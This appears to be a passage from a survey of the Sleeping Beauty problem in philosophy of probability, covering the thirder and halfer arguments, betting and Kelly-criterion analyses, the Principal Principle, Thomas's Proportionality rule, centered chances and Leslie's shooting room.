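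A guest in the greeting game might never have heard from the host, but Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake. It therefore seems that waking can't be evidence about the coin. What has changed is that she no longer knows the day, and she can wake on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. She could be in any of three situations:

- heads, and it is Monday
- tails, and it is Monday
- tails, and it is Tuesday

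If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, so even a complete history of the world wouldn't tell her which of the two days it is.

### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga argues as follows:

1. Suppose Beauty wakes and learns that the coin landed tails. It could be Monday or Tuesday, the two wakings feel the same, and the same facts about the world hold on both days. She should therefore give the two days equal credence. It follows that before she learned the result, she should already have given tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday equal credence.
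2. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then instead of on Sunday. This shouldn't affect what Beauty believes when she wakes, so suppose they do.
3. Now suppose she wakes and learns that it is Monday. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads-Monday and tails-Monday must therefore have had equal credence too.
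4. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3. Only one of the three situations includes heads.

*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (Walleghem, 2024) shows that Elga's method gives a different answer for a biased coin, so it doesn't simply divide 1 by the number of situations. If the chance of heads is 1/4, the two tails situations are still equally likely, but given that it is Monday, tails is three times as likely as heads. The credences are then in the ratio 1 to 3 to 3, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/7. In general, if there are *N* wakings on tails and one on heads, her odds on heads are the chance odds divided by *N*.

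On this answer, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, but she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday. She also knows that in the meantime she won't learn anything that rules out a way the world might be, and that her reasoning will stay sound. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, her credence should therefore already be 1/3 on Sunday. Elga instead regards the case as a counterexample to the principle. On Sunday, Beauty considers the time irrelevant to how the coin lands, but when she wakes, she considers it relevant. Her credence in heads would be 1/2 if she knew it was Monday and 0 if she knew it was Tuesday. She gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

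### Lewis and the double halfers

David Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga. He argued that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at its Sunday value of 1/2 because waking gives her no new evidence relevant to the toss. He agreed with Elga that the two tails situations deserve equal credence, so each gets 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails-Tuesday, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

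This is hard to accept if the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening. After learning that it was Monday, Beauty would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed would land heads. If tails meant 99 wakings instead of two, she would be 99% confident. Lewis accepted the 2/3, which commits him to saying that learning the day can justify departing from the coin's known chance.

Double halfers try to avoid this by answering 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

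| View | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Credence in heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last row is incompatible with ordinary conditionalization, which would raise Beauty's credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, as it does for Lewis. To keep that credence at 1/2 under the usual rule, she would have to wake up with a credence of 1/2 in tails-Monday, which would leave nothing for Tuesday and make her certain that it was Monday. Double halfers instead change the rule for learning what day it is.

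*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) gives an example in which one such rule goes badly wrong. Suppose you have no idea what day in June it is. Someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight. If it landed heads and today is not June 1, you will die within five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. By ordinary conditionalization, your credence in heads should fall to 1/31, since only one of the 30 heads possibilities remains, along with all 30 tails possibilities. The alternative rule transfers the credence of the excluded heads possibilities to the one that remains, so you would be 50% confident that the coin landed heads and that today happens to be June 1.

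Thirders seem to be the largest group. Ackermans says most published positions are thirder. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) cites a review by Peter Winkler, who thinks that most philosophers are thirders but that publication bias hides this.

### Counting wakings and counting runs

If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, they would wake Beauty about 1,500 times. The share of heads depends on what one counts.

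| What one counts | After heads | After tails | Share after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| All wakings | 500 | 1,000 | 1/3 |
| Monday wakings | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Monday wakings, after drawing one waking at random from each run | 500 | 250 | 2/3 |

The last row gives Lewis's 2/3, but only if someone draws a single waking from each run and ignores the others, which nobody in the experiment does.

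Elga mentions counting all wakings as a simple argument for 1/3. Zhang (2026) replies in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that this confuses a weight with a probability. If a game pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but the probability of heads is still 1/2. The comparison isn't exact, because Beauty has to form a credence at every waking, and nobody forms one for every dollar. But Zhang is right that the count can't settle the question alone. A guest in the greeting game is greeted at most once per game, whereas Beauty wakes twice in each tails run.

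Betting doesn't settle the question either. Suppose a ticket pays $3 if the coin lands heads. If Beauty buys one at every waking, she buys 1,500 tickets in 1,000 runs and 500 of them win, so she breaks even at $1 a ticket, which fits a credence of 1/3. If she buys one ticket per run, on Sunday, she breaks even at $1.50, which fits a credence of 1/2.

A halfer can avoid paying too much at each waking by reasoning that if the coin landed tails, she will buy two losing tickets, since she will make the same choice both times. The most she should pay depends on both her credence and whether she accounts for buying two tickets.

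| Credence in heads | Highest price if she considers only this ticket | Highest price if she also considers the other waking |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| 1/2 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

A thirder who considers only the present ticket and a halfer who considers both tickets both get the correct price of $1. The thirder is using *causal decision theory*, judging a choice only by what it brings about. The halfer is using *evidential decision theory*, which means also considering what the choice indicates about Beauty's other decision.

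The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used the same doubling to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her slightly more than $15 if the coin lands tails and loses her $15 if it lands heads. At each waking, he offers a bet that wins her slightly more than $10 on heads and loses her $10 on tails. A halfer who considers each bet separately accepts them all. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins about $10, and if it lands tails, she wins about $15 and loses $10 twice, so she ends up about $5 poorer either way.

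Zhang replies that Beauty should follow evidential decision theory and refuse the waking bets, because she would lose $20 in total on tails. But the philosopher Rachael Briggs found a similar trap for thirders who reason this way. Beauty bets $15 on heads on Sunday, and at each waking she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. A thirder who expects to collect the $5 twice values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0, so she accepts it if offered a few extra cents. She too loses about $5 overall, whichever way the coin lands.

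Zhang concludes that evidential decision theory suits the problem better, and that 1/2 must therefore be correct. One reason is that when Beauty decides on Monday, her Tuesday decision is still to come, whereas causal decision theory is usually applied to facts that are already fixed. Another is that a halfer who follows causal decision theory loses more as the number of wakings increases. This second reason is the weakest part of the betting argument, because a thirder who follows causal decision theory refuses the waking bets in both traps. The growing losses are evidence against combining causal decision theory with a credence of 1/2, but they don't show which of the two is wrong.

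### The best stake

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that these arguments ignore how much of her wealth Beauty risks. He applies the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. Suppose Beauty stakes a fraction *b* of her money on tails at each waking, at even odds, and keeps whatever she has for the next run. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − *b*, and tails multiplies it by (1 + *b*)². One run of each kind therefore multiplies it by

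**(1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)²**

This is largest when *b* is 1/3. Her wealth then grows by a factor of 32/27 over the two runs, or about 8.9% per run. If she maximised her expected winnings instead, she would stake everything each time and go bankrupt the first time the coin landed heads.

If Beauty is a thirder, she chooses the same stake *b* whether she plans on Sunday or decides when she wakes. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and counts two bets if the coin lands tails. On waking she gives heads 1/3 and counts one bet. Both calculations maximise log(1 − *b*) + 2 log(1 + *b*), apart from a constant factor, so she has no reason to abandon her plan.

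Abramowitz also proves that no Dutch book can trap a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow in the long run. A halfer who applies the same test can be trapped. For example, a Sunday bet might double her wealth on tails and reduce it by 34% on heads, and each waking bet might increase it by 50% on heads and reduce it by 33% on tails. She would accept each bet, since 0.66 × 2 and 1.5 × 0.67 are both greater than 1. But after all the bets she has lost 1% of her wealth on heads and about 10% on tails.

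But this halfer, like Hitchcock's, mistakenly counts the waking bet only once on tails. If she multiplied by 0.67 twice, she would refuse the bet, and her test for accepting a waking bet would be the same as the thirder's. Abramowitz has shown how Beauty should bet, but a halfer can bet that way too.

### Is "I am awake now" news?

Lewis was right that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. But "I am awake now" is a different statement, and Walleghem argues that it is evidence about the coin. He repeats the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), where a prince who doesn't know the day looks in on Beauty.

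Suppose each waking lasts an hour and the prince arrives at a random moment in the 48 hours of the experiment. The probability that he finds her awake is 1/48 on heads and 2/48 on tails, so finding her awake should lower his credence in heads to 1/3. Finding her asleep should raise it slightly, to 47/93, or about 50.5%. Like the visitor to the machine's rooms, his arrival gives Beauty no evidence about the toss. But once they have met, they seem to have the same evidence. Walleghem concludes that her credence should also be 1/3, and that it must have been 1/3 before he came in.

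Walleghem's argument is weakest where it applies the figures of 1/48 and 2/48 to Beauty herself. The prince arrived at a time drawn at random from the 48 hours, but the moment at which Beauty asks her question was not drawn at all. A halfer can therefore reply, as for the machine's occupant, that Beauty could not have found herself asleep.

But a halfer who follows Lewis then has to disagree with the prince while he is standing in front of her, and this can lose her money. In 4,800 runs, the prince would find her awake about 50 times after heads and 100 times after tails. Suppose Beauty can buy the $3 ticket only when he is there. She breaks even if she pays $1, but with a credence of 1/2 in heads she would pay up to $1.50. She can't avoid the loss by lowering her price to allow for a second ticket on tails, because the prince comes only once per run.

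Neal had earlier given Beauty a companion, whom the researchers wake on both days and whose memory of Monday they also erase. It seems natural for him to start with a credence of 1/2 in heads and lower it to 1/3 when he sees Beauty awake. The two can talk freely, so it is hard to see why she should disagree. If everyone's wakings form one reference class, SSA gives the companion 4/7 at first and 2/5 after he sees her, and gives Beauty 2/5 as well. Neal finds these answers doubtful because they depend on how many companions she has.

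Ackermans tries to answer the objection that Beauty could not have found herself asleep. Suppose that early each morning she has a dream in which she knows she is dreaming and can reason clearly. She dreams on both days whether the coin lands heads or tails, so dreaming gives her no reason to change her credence in heads from 1/2. She doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, so she gives 1/4 to each of four situations, including heads-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads-Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. Her credence would still have to fall below 1/2 if she didn't consider the two days equally likely, as long as she gave heads-Tuesday some credence.

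A halfer can reply that Beauty doesn't have such dreams in the original problem. Ackermans argues that the dreams shouldn't matter, because remembering a dream she would have had anyway is no evidence about the coin. This assumes that rational belief depends only on present evidence, not on earlier beliefs. The assumption is plausible, but some halfers reject it.

### Waking as a message

Shafer's demand for a protocol also applies to Beauty. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares Beauty with Judy, the lost soldier who radios her headquarters. Judy starts out thinking she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. In the version that matches Beauty's case, she learns that *if* she is in Red territory, she is in one particular area of it. This rules out the other Red area and leaves three. Bovens argues that Judy's credence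 in being in Red territory should be 1/3, and that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 for the same reason.

Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, reply that this repeats the error Shafer described, because it ignores the messages Judy might have received instead. Suppose headquarters always sends a message of the form "If you are in Red territory, you are in this Red area", and names the correct area if she is in Red territory and a random Red area if she is in Blue. The message she received is twice as likely if she is in the Red area it names as if she is in either Blue area. The three remaining areas have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so her credence in being in Red territory is 1/2.

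Beauty knows that the researchers will wake her in heads-Monday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday, but not in heads-Tuesday. Because the message "you are awake" is equally probable in each of the three remaining situations, she can safely rescale her credences in them to sum to 1. If she began with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four situations, her credence in heads becomes 1/3.

The weakest step is the starting credence of 1/4 for each situation. Beauty never held these credences on Sunday, because she knew then that it was Sunday. A halfer can also describe the message Beauty receives as the news that she is awake at some point in the run, whether she receives it once or twice. On this description, the news is certain on both heads and tails, so her credence stays at 1/2. Knowing the host's rule settles the Monty Hall problem, but here both sides know exactly what the researchers will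 do and still disagree about whether the evidence is a waking or a whole run.

### Beauty on an ordinary probability space

Some philosophers treat uncertainty about the day as a different kind of thing from uncertainty about the coin. Barlow places both in an ordinary probability space whose elements are pairs, such as tails and Tuesday. An outsider needs only the probabilities for the coin, but Beauty needs probabilities for the pairs. Apart from a technical condition about events with probability 0, Barlow proposes three principles for choosing them:

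- **Indifference:** if Beauty knew on which days the researchers woke her, she should consider each of those days equally likely to be today.
- **Equivalent information:** if an outsider telephones her room on a particular day and she answers, and both know what day it is, they should have the same credence in heads.
- **The Principal Principle:** Lewis's rule, but without its exception for inadmissible evidence.

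Let *x* be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. By indifference, her credence in tails-Monday is (1 − *x*)/2. An outsider who telephones on Monday will get an answer however the coin landed, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2. By equivalent information, Beauty's credence on learning that it is Monday must also be 1/2, so heads-Monday and tails-Monday must have equal credence:

***x* = (1 − *x*)/2, so *x* = 1/3**

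But the Principal Principle requires *x* to be 1/2. Barlow proves that such a conflict always arises if the number of wakings can vary among outcomes with at least one waking. In Beauty's case, only the thirder's probabilities remain possible if the Principal Principle is dropped. Lewis's probabilities satisfy indifference and the Principal Principle but violate equivalent information.

So equivalent information is the principle a halfer will question. The outsider learns that Beauty is awake on Monday, while Beauty learns that *this* waking is on Monday. Barlow acknowledges that these differ, because Beauty can be awake on both Monday and Tuesday of the same run, but her present waking can be on only one of them. He defends the principle by proving that, in experiments that unfold day by day, it amounts to giving random events in one's future their known chances. This makes the principle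 hard to reject, though Lewis had already accepted departing from a known chance when he gave probability 2/3 to heads on a fair coin not yet tossed.

### Can halfers resist the argument for 1/3?

In defending 1/2, Zhang rejects Elga's claim that the time of the toss makes no difference. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, Beauty knows when she learns that it is Monday that the coin has not yet been tossed. Zhang follows the philosopher Marc Burock in arguing that her credence of 1/2 in heads at that point depends on this extra information. If they toss the coin on Sunday, she knows instead that it has already landed. For this case, Zhang gives heads-Monday a credence of 1/2 and tails-Monday 1/4, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

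These starting credences are already the halfer's answer, so the calculation can't support it. Zhang's position also has the awkward consequence that Beauty should wake with a credence of 1/3 if the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening but 1/2 if they toss it on Sunday, even though her experiences are the same in both cases. The 1/3 follows by ordinary conditionalization if her credence on Monday should be 1/2 when the toss is still to come and the two tails situations are equally likely.

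Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who considered a game that ends when a coin lands heads or after two tosses. D'Alembert treated its three results (heads, tails then heads, and two tails) as equally likely, although the first has a probability of 1/2. Elga's argument doesn't rest on that mistake, since it gives 1/7 for the biased coin, not 1/3. The criticism would be fair against someone who gave each of Beauty's situations 1/3 merely because there are three of them.

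The philosopher Michael Titelbaum's version of the problem, Technicolor Beauty, is a harder test for halfers. On Sunday evening, a friend rolls a die. If the result is odd, he shows Beauty a red paper when she wakes on Monday and a blue one if she wakes on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the colours. The four combinations of heads or tails with odd or even each have a probability of 1/4. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because then she would have seen only blue. Her credence in heads falls to 1/3, as it also does if she sees blue.

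*A challenge for halfers* objects that it would be "absurdly irrational" to keep a credence of 1/2 in a case like this. Beauty knows that whatever she sees when she opens her eyes will give her a reason to lower her credence, so she might as well lower it without looking.

Zhang replies that the colours don't exclude each other, because on tails Beauty sees both. The probability of seeing red at some point in the run is 3/4, and so is the probability of seeing blue. Her credence of 1/2 therefore doesn't have to be an average of the two credences of 1/3. This is correct about whole runs, but Beauty has to decide what to believe at a particular waking, when she sees exactly one colour.

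If Beauty conditions on facts about whole runs, her credence in heads must fall to 1/3 whenever something distinguishes one waking from another. Even a fly on the wall is enough, which is why Neal's method also gives 1/3 here. A halfer can avoid this result by following Lewis and conditioning on what she sees now, but then she faces the bet with the prince.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends a credence of 1/2 in heads while accepting that Beauty's evidence alone supports 1/3. Because the drug prevents her from keeping what she learns on Monday, she can't update her beliefs as an ideal reasoner would and needs the best fallback. Schwarz has her choose a rule on Sunday for what to believe when she wakes, to make her beliefs as accurate as possible. If the coin lands tails, she will apply the rule twice. The best credence in heads is 1/2 if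 she averages the accuracy of those two beliefs, but 1/3 if she adds their accuracies together.

Ackermans points out that the averaging rule gives different answers depending on when the researchers give Beauty the drug. In Schwarz's version, they give it on Monday night only if the coin landed tails. In Lewis's version, they give it on Monday night either way, so after heads she has to start again from her Sunday beliefs on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. Wednesday then makes up half of the average for heads, and the credence in heads that the rule recommends on waking falls to 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug follows every waking, it is 3/7. These differences are hard to justify, because Beauty knows when she wakes that it isn't Wednesday.

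Ackermans then repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This gives a credence of 1/2 in all three versions, but a different one if she has the dreams described earlier. A defender would have to explain why a dream that isn't about the coin should change her credence.

Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, traces the dispute to whether there are genuine rules for how beliefs should change over time. He thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer if there are such rules, and 1/3 is the answer if there aren't. He also discusses a question Kenny Easwaran raised for thirders, about what Beauty should believe on Wednesday. Intuitively, her credence in heads should then be 1/2, so thirders have to explain why it falls to 1/3 and later recovers. Elga's account suggests an explanation for versions in which her memories on Wednesday don't reveal the result.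 When Beauty wakes during the experiment, she doesn't know what day it is, and if it is Tuesday, the coin landed tails. On Wednesday she knows the day again, and she would have reached it however the coin landed.

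## Which evidence overrides a known chance?

Halfers and thirders agree that Beauty's coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but they disagree about when that chance should determine her credence. Lewis held that her credence in heads should be 2/3 once she knows it is Monday, because he regarded that news as inadmissible evidence. We need a more exact statement of the Principal Principle to judge whether he was entitled to regard it that way.

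### The principle and its exception

Lewis states the principle in terms of *initial credences*, those that a reasonable person would start from before she had any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is *x*. Let E be any proposition that is compatible with X and admissible at that time. Then

**initial credence in A, given X and E = *x***

If you are unsure of the chance of an event, your credence in it should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your confidence in each. In Lewis's example, you are 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80%, or 62%.

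The principle can't hold for every E. Schwarz points out in *Can evidence be inadmissible?* that if E includes the statement that A is false, the laws of probability set the credence in A to 0, whatever the chance was. Lewis didn't define admissibility, but he described two kinds of information that are generally admissible: history up to the time in question, and information about how chances depend on history. In the labyrinth, for example, you may know at 11:00 that *if* you reach a certain junction by 11:30, your chance of success will then be 26%. But the news that your chance at 11:30 *will* be 26% is inadmissible at 11:00, because it reveals that you will have bad luck in the first half hour.

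Lewis also gave a second version, which needs no such clause. It conditions on the complete history of a world up to some time and a complete theory of how chances in that world depend on history. Given both, your initial credence in A should equal the chance of A at that time.

*Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle* (Meacham, 2010) uses the second version to supply the missing definition of admissible evidence. Each pair of a history and a theory leaves many futures open. Evidence is inadmissible if, combined with X, it excludes some but not all of the futures that a pair leaves open. Otherwise it is admissible. By this definition, a record of earlier tosses is admissible, but the news that today's coin landed heads is not.

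Meacham shows that the principle would be too weak if we avoided this question by dropping E and requiring only that credence in A, given X, be *x*. Suppose two possible histories are equally probable and each gives heads a chance of 1/2. A person could be certain of tails after the first history and certain of heads after the second, and still satisfy the weakened rule, because her credences average 1/2. With the admissibility clause, the principle applies to each history separately and rules this out.

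### Chances that already include the evidence

The friend with the coin mentions the toss after it has landed, so her remark is inadmissible, and Lewis's principle doesn't directly say what to believe once you have heard it. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from a version that does, which he credits to Meacham and to unpublished work by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius:

**credence in H, given E and that the chance of H given E is *p* = *p***

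Here E can be everything you know about the toss. The chance of heads *given that your friend mentions the toss* is 4/5, and so is your credence. For a guest in the greeting game, the chance of heads given that the host greets her is 1/3. For someone who has seen the coin land heads, the chance of heads given heads is 1.

In each of these cases, the evidence overrides the plain chance of 1/2 only because credence should instead match the chance conditional on that evidence. Ordinary selection effects therefore require no exception to the link between credence and chance. The difficult cases are those in which the evidence, or the claim in question, is about oneself.

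### The two sheds

Thomas imagines twins, Carlos and Ramon, and two windowless sheds. If a fair coin lands heads, Ramon goes to Shed 1 and Carlos to Shed 2, and if it lands tails, the other way round. In the dark, both develop partial amnesia. Each remembers the arrangement but no longer knows which twin he is, which shed he is in or how the coin landed.

One of them considers the claim "I am in this shed". Whether he is Carlos or Ramon, and whether this is Shed 1 or Shed 2, the chance that he would be in it was 1/2. He therefore knows that the claim had a chance of 1/2, but he is certain that it is true.

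Proper names can cause the same problem. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she gives the name "Topper" to whichever side will land face up. She is certain that Topper will land face up. But Topper is either heads or tails, and each has only a 1/2 chance of landing face up. Thomas's explanation is that chance depends on which side, person or shed a word refers to, while credence depends on what the thinker can rule out. Suzy can rule out Topper landing face down without knowing which side Topper is.

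One remedy would be to apply the principle only to *neutral* claims, but it would then not apply to anyone watching an ordinary coin toss. Neutral claims, such as "The coin landed heads", describe the world from outside, without words such as "I", "now" or "Topper". The evidence would have to be neutral too, and nobody's is, because even "I am sitting" locates the speaker in the world. The principle would apply only to people who had no idea who they were or what time it was.

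Thomas therefore allows self-locating evidence as long as it is equally precise in every case. Suppose that H and E are neutral, and that "I am G" picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world that E leaves open. Then

**credence in H, given E and "I am G" = chance of H given E**

If one twin remembers that he is Carlos, his evidence fits one person if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, so his credence in heads should be 1/2. The same applies if he learns only that he is in Shed 1, which holds Ramon if the coin lands heads and Carlos if it lands tails. "I am in this shed" is not neutral, so the rule gives him no reason to doubt it.

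### Deriving 1/3 for Beauty

On Sunday, Beauty knows who she is and what day it is. Her evidence fits one moment on heads and one on tails, so Thomas's principle gives heads 1/2. When she wakes, it fits one waking on heads but two on tails, and the principle no longer applies directly. It does apply to two things she might learn next:

1. If she learned that it is Monday, her evidence would fit one waking on heads and one on tails. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, so heads-Monday and tails-Monday must already have equal credence.
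2. If she learned that this is the last waking of the run, it would have to be Monday if the coin landed heads and Tuesday if it landed tails. Her evidence would again fit one waking on each side, so heads-Monday and tails-Tuesday must also have equal credence.

All three situations therefore have equal credence, and heads gets 1/3.

Elga reached the same answer by assuming that if Beauty learned the coin landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. Thomas derives that equality from the coin's chance, which makes the argument harder to resist for someone like Adlam, who thinks we need not divide our credence evenly between indistinguishable observers. The method also works if Beauty is sure to wake on both days. Suppose an unrelated fair coin is tossed, and she might learn either that it is Monday or that "it is Monday and that coin landed heads, or it is Tuesday and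 it landed tails". If her credence in heads should be 1/2 in both cases, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday must be equally likely. To reject this, Adlam would have to say that some evidence of this kind overrides a known chance, even though it leaves exactly one waking for each result.

Halfers can also reject a step. Lewis calls news of what day it is inadmissible, and double halfers give up ordinary conditionalization. Thomas argues that both positions are hard to build into a general theory, though he doesn't prove either wrong. Once Beauty hears the date on Monday, she knows her place in time as precisely as she did on Sunday, so it is unclear why her credence should match the chance on one day and not on the other.

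### Proportionality

From this principle and some technical assumptions, Thomas proves a more general rule that he calls Proportionality. It counts *cases*, each of which is a person at a time, and averages their number over the possible outcomes in proportion to the outcomes' chances:

**credence in a claim = expected number of cases that fit both the claim and your evidence ÷ expected number that fit your evidence**

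When Beauty wakes, her evidence fits one case if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. The expected number of such cases is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, and the expected number in which the coin landed heads is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Dividing 1/2 by 3/2 gives 1/3.

The same calculation covers several of the earlier puzzles:

| Person and claim | Expected cases that fit the evidence | Expected cases that also fit the claim | Credence |
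|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty on waking: heads | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Beauty, told it is Monday: heads | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Occupant of the machine's dark room: heads | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The same occupant, after seeing "1": heads | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Person who chose between two dark rooms by a fair coin: crowded room | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Anyone in those rooms who has forgotten how she came in: crowded room | 1,011 | 1,000.5 | 99% |

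The figures for the machine match those of the Self-Indication Assumption, but Thomas doesn't regard existence as evidence for a large population. He argues that even if nature drew people from a stock like Aaronson's warehouse of souls, a person might know without evidence that she exists, and then her existence couldn't change her credences. He starts with someone who knows exactly where she is, and whose credences should therefore equal the known chances. She should favour larger numbers only if she loses that knowledge.

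This is a better foundation than the imaginary draw, though it covers less. This form of proportionality needs known chances, so it doesn't settle how to compare two scientific theories whose truth isn't a matter of chance. Thomas suggests that similar reasoning could work with judgements of plausibility instead of chances.

Duplicates are the problem that troubles Thomas most. The universe may be so large that someone elsewhere has exactly your evidence. Suppose a fair coin toss determined whether there would be one copy of you and your surroundings (heads) or a million copies, far apart (tails). However carefully you looked around, your evidence would fit one case on heads and a million on tails, so your credence in heads should be about one in a million. Thomas accepts this consequence, but points out that it doesn't affect ordinary coin tosses, because the expected number of your duplicates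 doesn't depend on how those coins land.

### Chances of being somewhere

Wilhelm's *Centering the Principal Principle* approaches the same problem differently. If the chance of heads is 1/2 throughout Monday, Lewis's principle seems to require Beauty to have a credence of 1/2 in heads both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Under ordinary conditionalization, she could have both credences only if she woke up certain that it was Monday, which is the double halfers' difficulty again.

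Lewis calls the news that it is Monday inadmissible because it is about the future and changes Beauty's credence in heads. Wilhelm objects that admissible news can have both features. In his example, Billy knows that two fair coins will be tossed in two days, so he is 3/4 confident that at least one will land heads. The next day he learns that someone has lost one of the coins and that there will be only one toss, so his credence falls to 1/2, which still matches the chance. The example doesn't fully answer Lewis, though, because Billy's news also lowers the chance to 1/2, whereas learning the day doesn't change the chance that Beauty's coin lands heads.

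Wilhelm's own solution assigns objective chances, which he calls *centered chances*, to self-locating claims. These can differ from person to person. For example, the chance of "I am Beth" is normally 1 for Beth and 0 for Billy. The ordinary chance that the coin lands heads is still 1/2 for everyone. But for Beauty, the centered chance that *this* is a waking in a run where the coin lands heads is 1/3 when she wakes and 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. Her credence should match that centered chance at both times.

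Thomas and Wilhelm assign Beauty the same credences. Thomas keeps a single chance for the coin and limits when it constrains her credence, whereas Wilhelm has it constrain her credence at every moment but adds new, centered chances. It therefore matters where the 1/3 comes from. One of Wilhelm's methods is to work out the rational credence first and infer the centered chance from it, which can't support the thirder against a halfer.

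Wilhelm's other method uses Lewis's theory that the laws of nature, and the chances they imply, belong to the best summary of everything that happens. Wilhelm imagines a world where everybody goes through Beauty's experiment each week. Two-thirds of the wakings on which people don't know the day fall on Monday, and a good summary would include that frequency. But he is again counting wakings instead of runs of the experiment, and halfers dispute that choice. Thomas's derivation is stronger here because it doesn't rely on a count.

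Wilhelm has another reason for believing in centered chances. In a very large universe, someone will almost certainly observe any given data, so some physicists think that a theory has to give the probability that *we* observe them. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, an experimenter may know that both results occurred and still wonder which branch she is on. These examples may show that physics needs probabilities for self-locating claims, but it would take further argument to show that those probabilities are features of the world in the way a coin's chance is.

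### The shooting room

John Leslie's shooting room seems to give one person two conflicting credences, each with a respectable argument. An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. On a double six, he shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise he lets them go, calls in nine new people and rolls again. Each new batch is nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so the next ones have 90 people, then 900, and so on. When a double six comes up, about 90% of everyone who entered will die, or all of them if it comes up on the first roll. Yet each batch has only a 1/36 chance of being shot.

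*The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock, 1999) describes George, who enters the room, and his mother, Tracy. George knows that he will die only if the next roll is a double six, so his credence in dying should apparently be 1/36. Tracy later hears that her son took part and that the game is over. Since 90% of the players died, it seems she should be 90% confident that he is dead.

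It helps to begin with a version in which the executioner lets the last batch go if he still hasn't rolled a double six. Suppose that he stops after three batches. In 36³, or 46,656, games, the average results are:

| How the game ends | Games | Entrants per game | Total entrants | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double six for batch 1 | 1,296 | 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Double six for batch 2 | 1,260 | 10 | 12,600 | 11,340 |
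| Double six for batch 3 | 1,225 | 100 | 122,500 | 110,250 |
| No double six | 42,875 | 100 | 4,287,500 | 0 |
| All games | 46,656 | – | 4,423,896 | 122,886 |

Dividing 122,886 by 4,423,896 gives exactly 1/36, and the ratio of expected deaths to expected entrants is the same for any cap. The executioner calls batch *n* with probability (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ and shoots it with probability (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/36. If the batch has *s* members, it therefore adds *s* × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected number of entrants and 1/36 of that to the expected number of deaths. Since the ratio is 1/36 for every batch, it is 1/36 for all of them together, however fast the batches grow. Proportionality also gives 1/36 for an entrant who doesn't know which batch she is in.

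The 90% figure is also correct, but only for games that end in a shooting. In the table, 122,886 of the 136,396 people in those games die, or 90.1%. Those games include only about 3% of all entrants. If Tracy learns that George's game ended with a double six, which was very improbable given that he took part, she should raise her credence in his death from 1/36 to about 90%.

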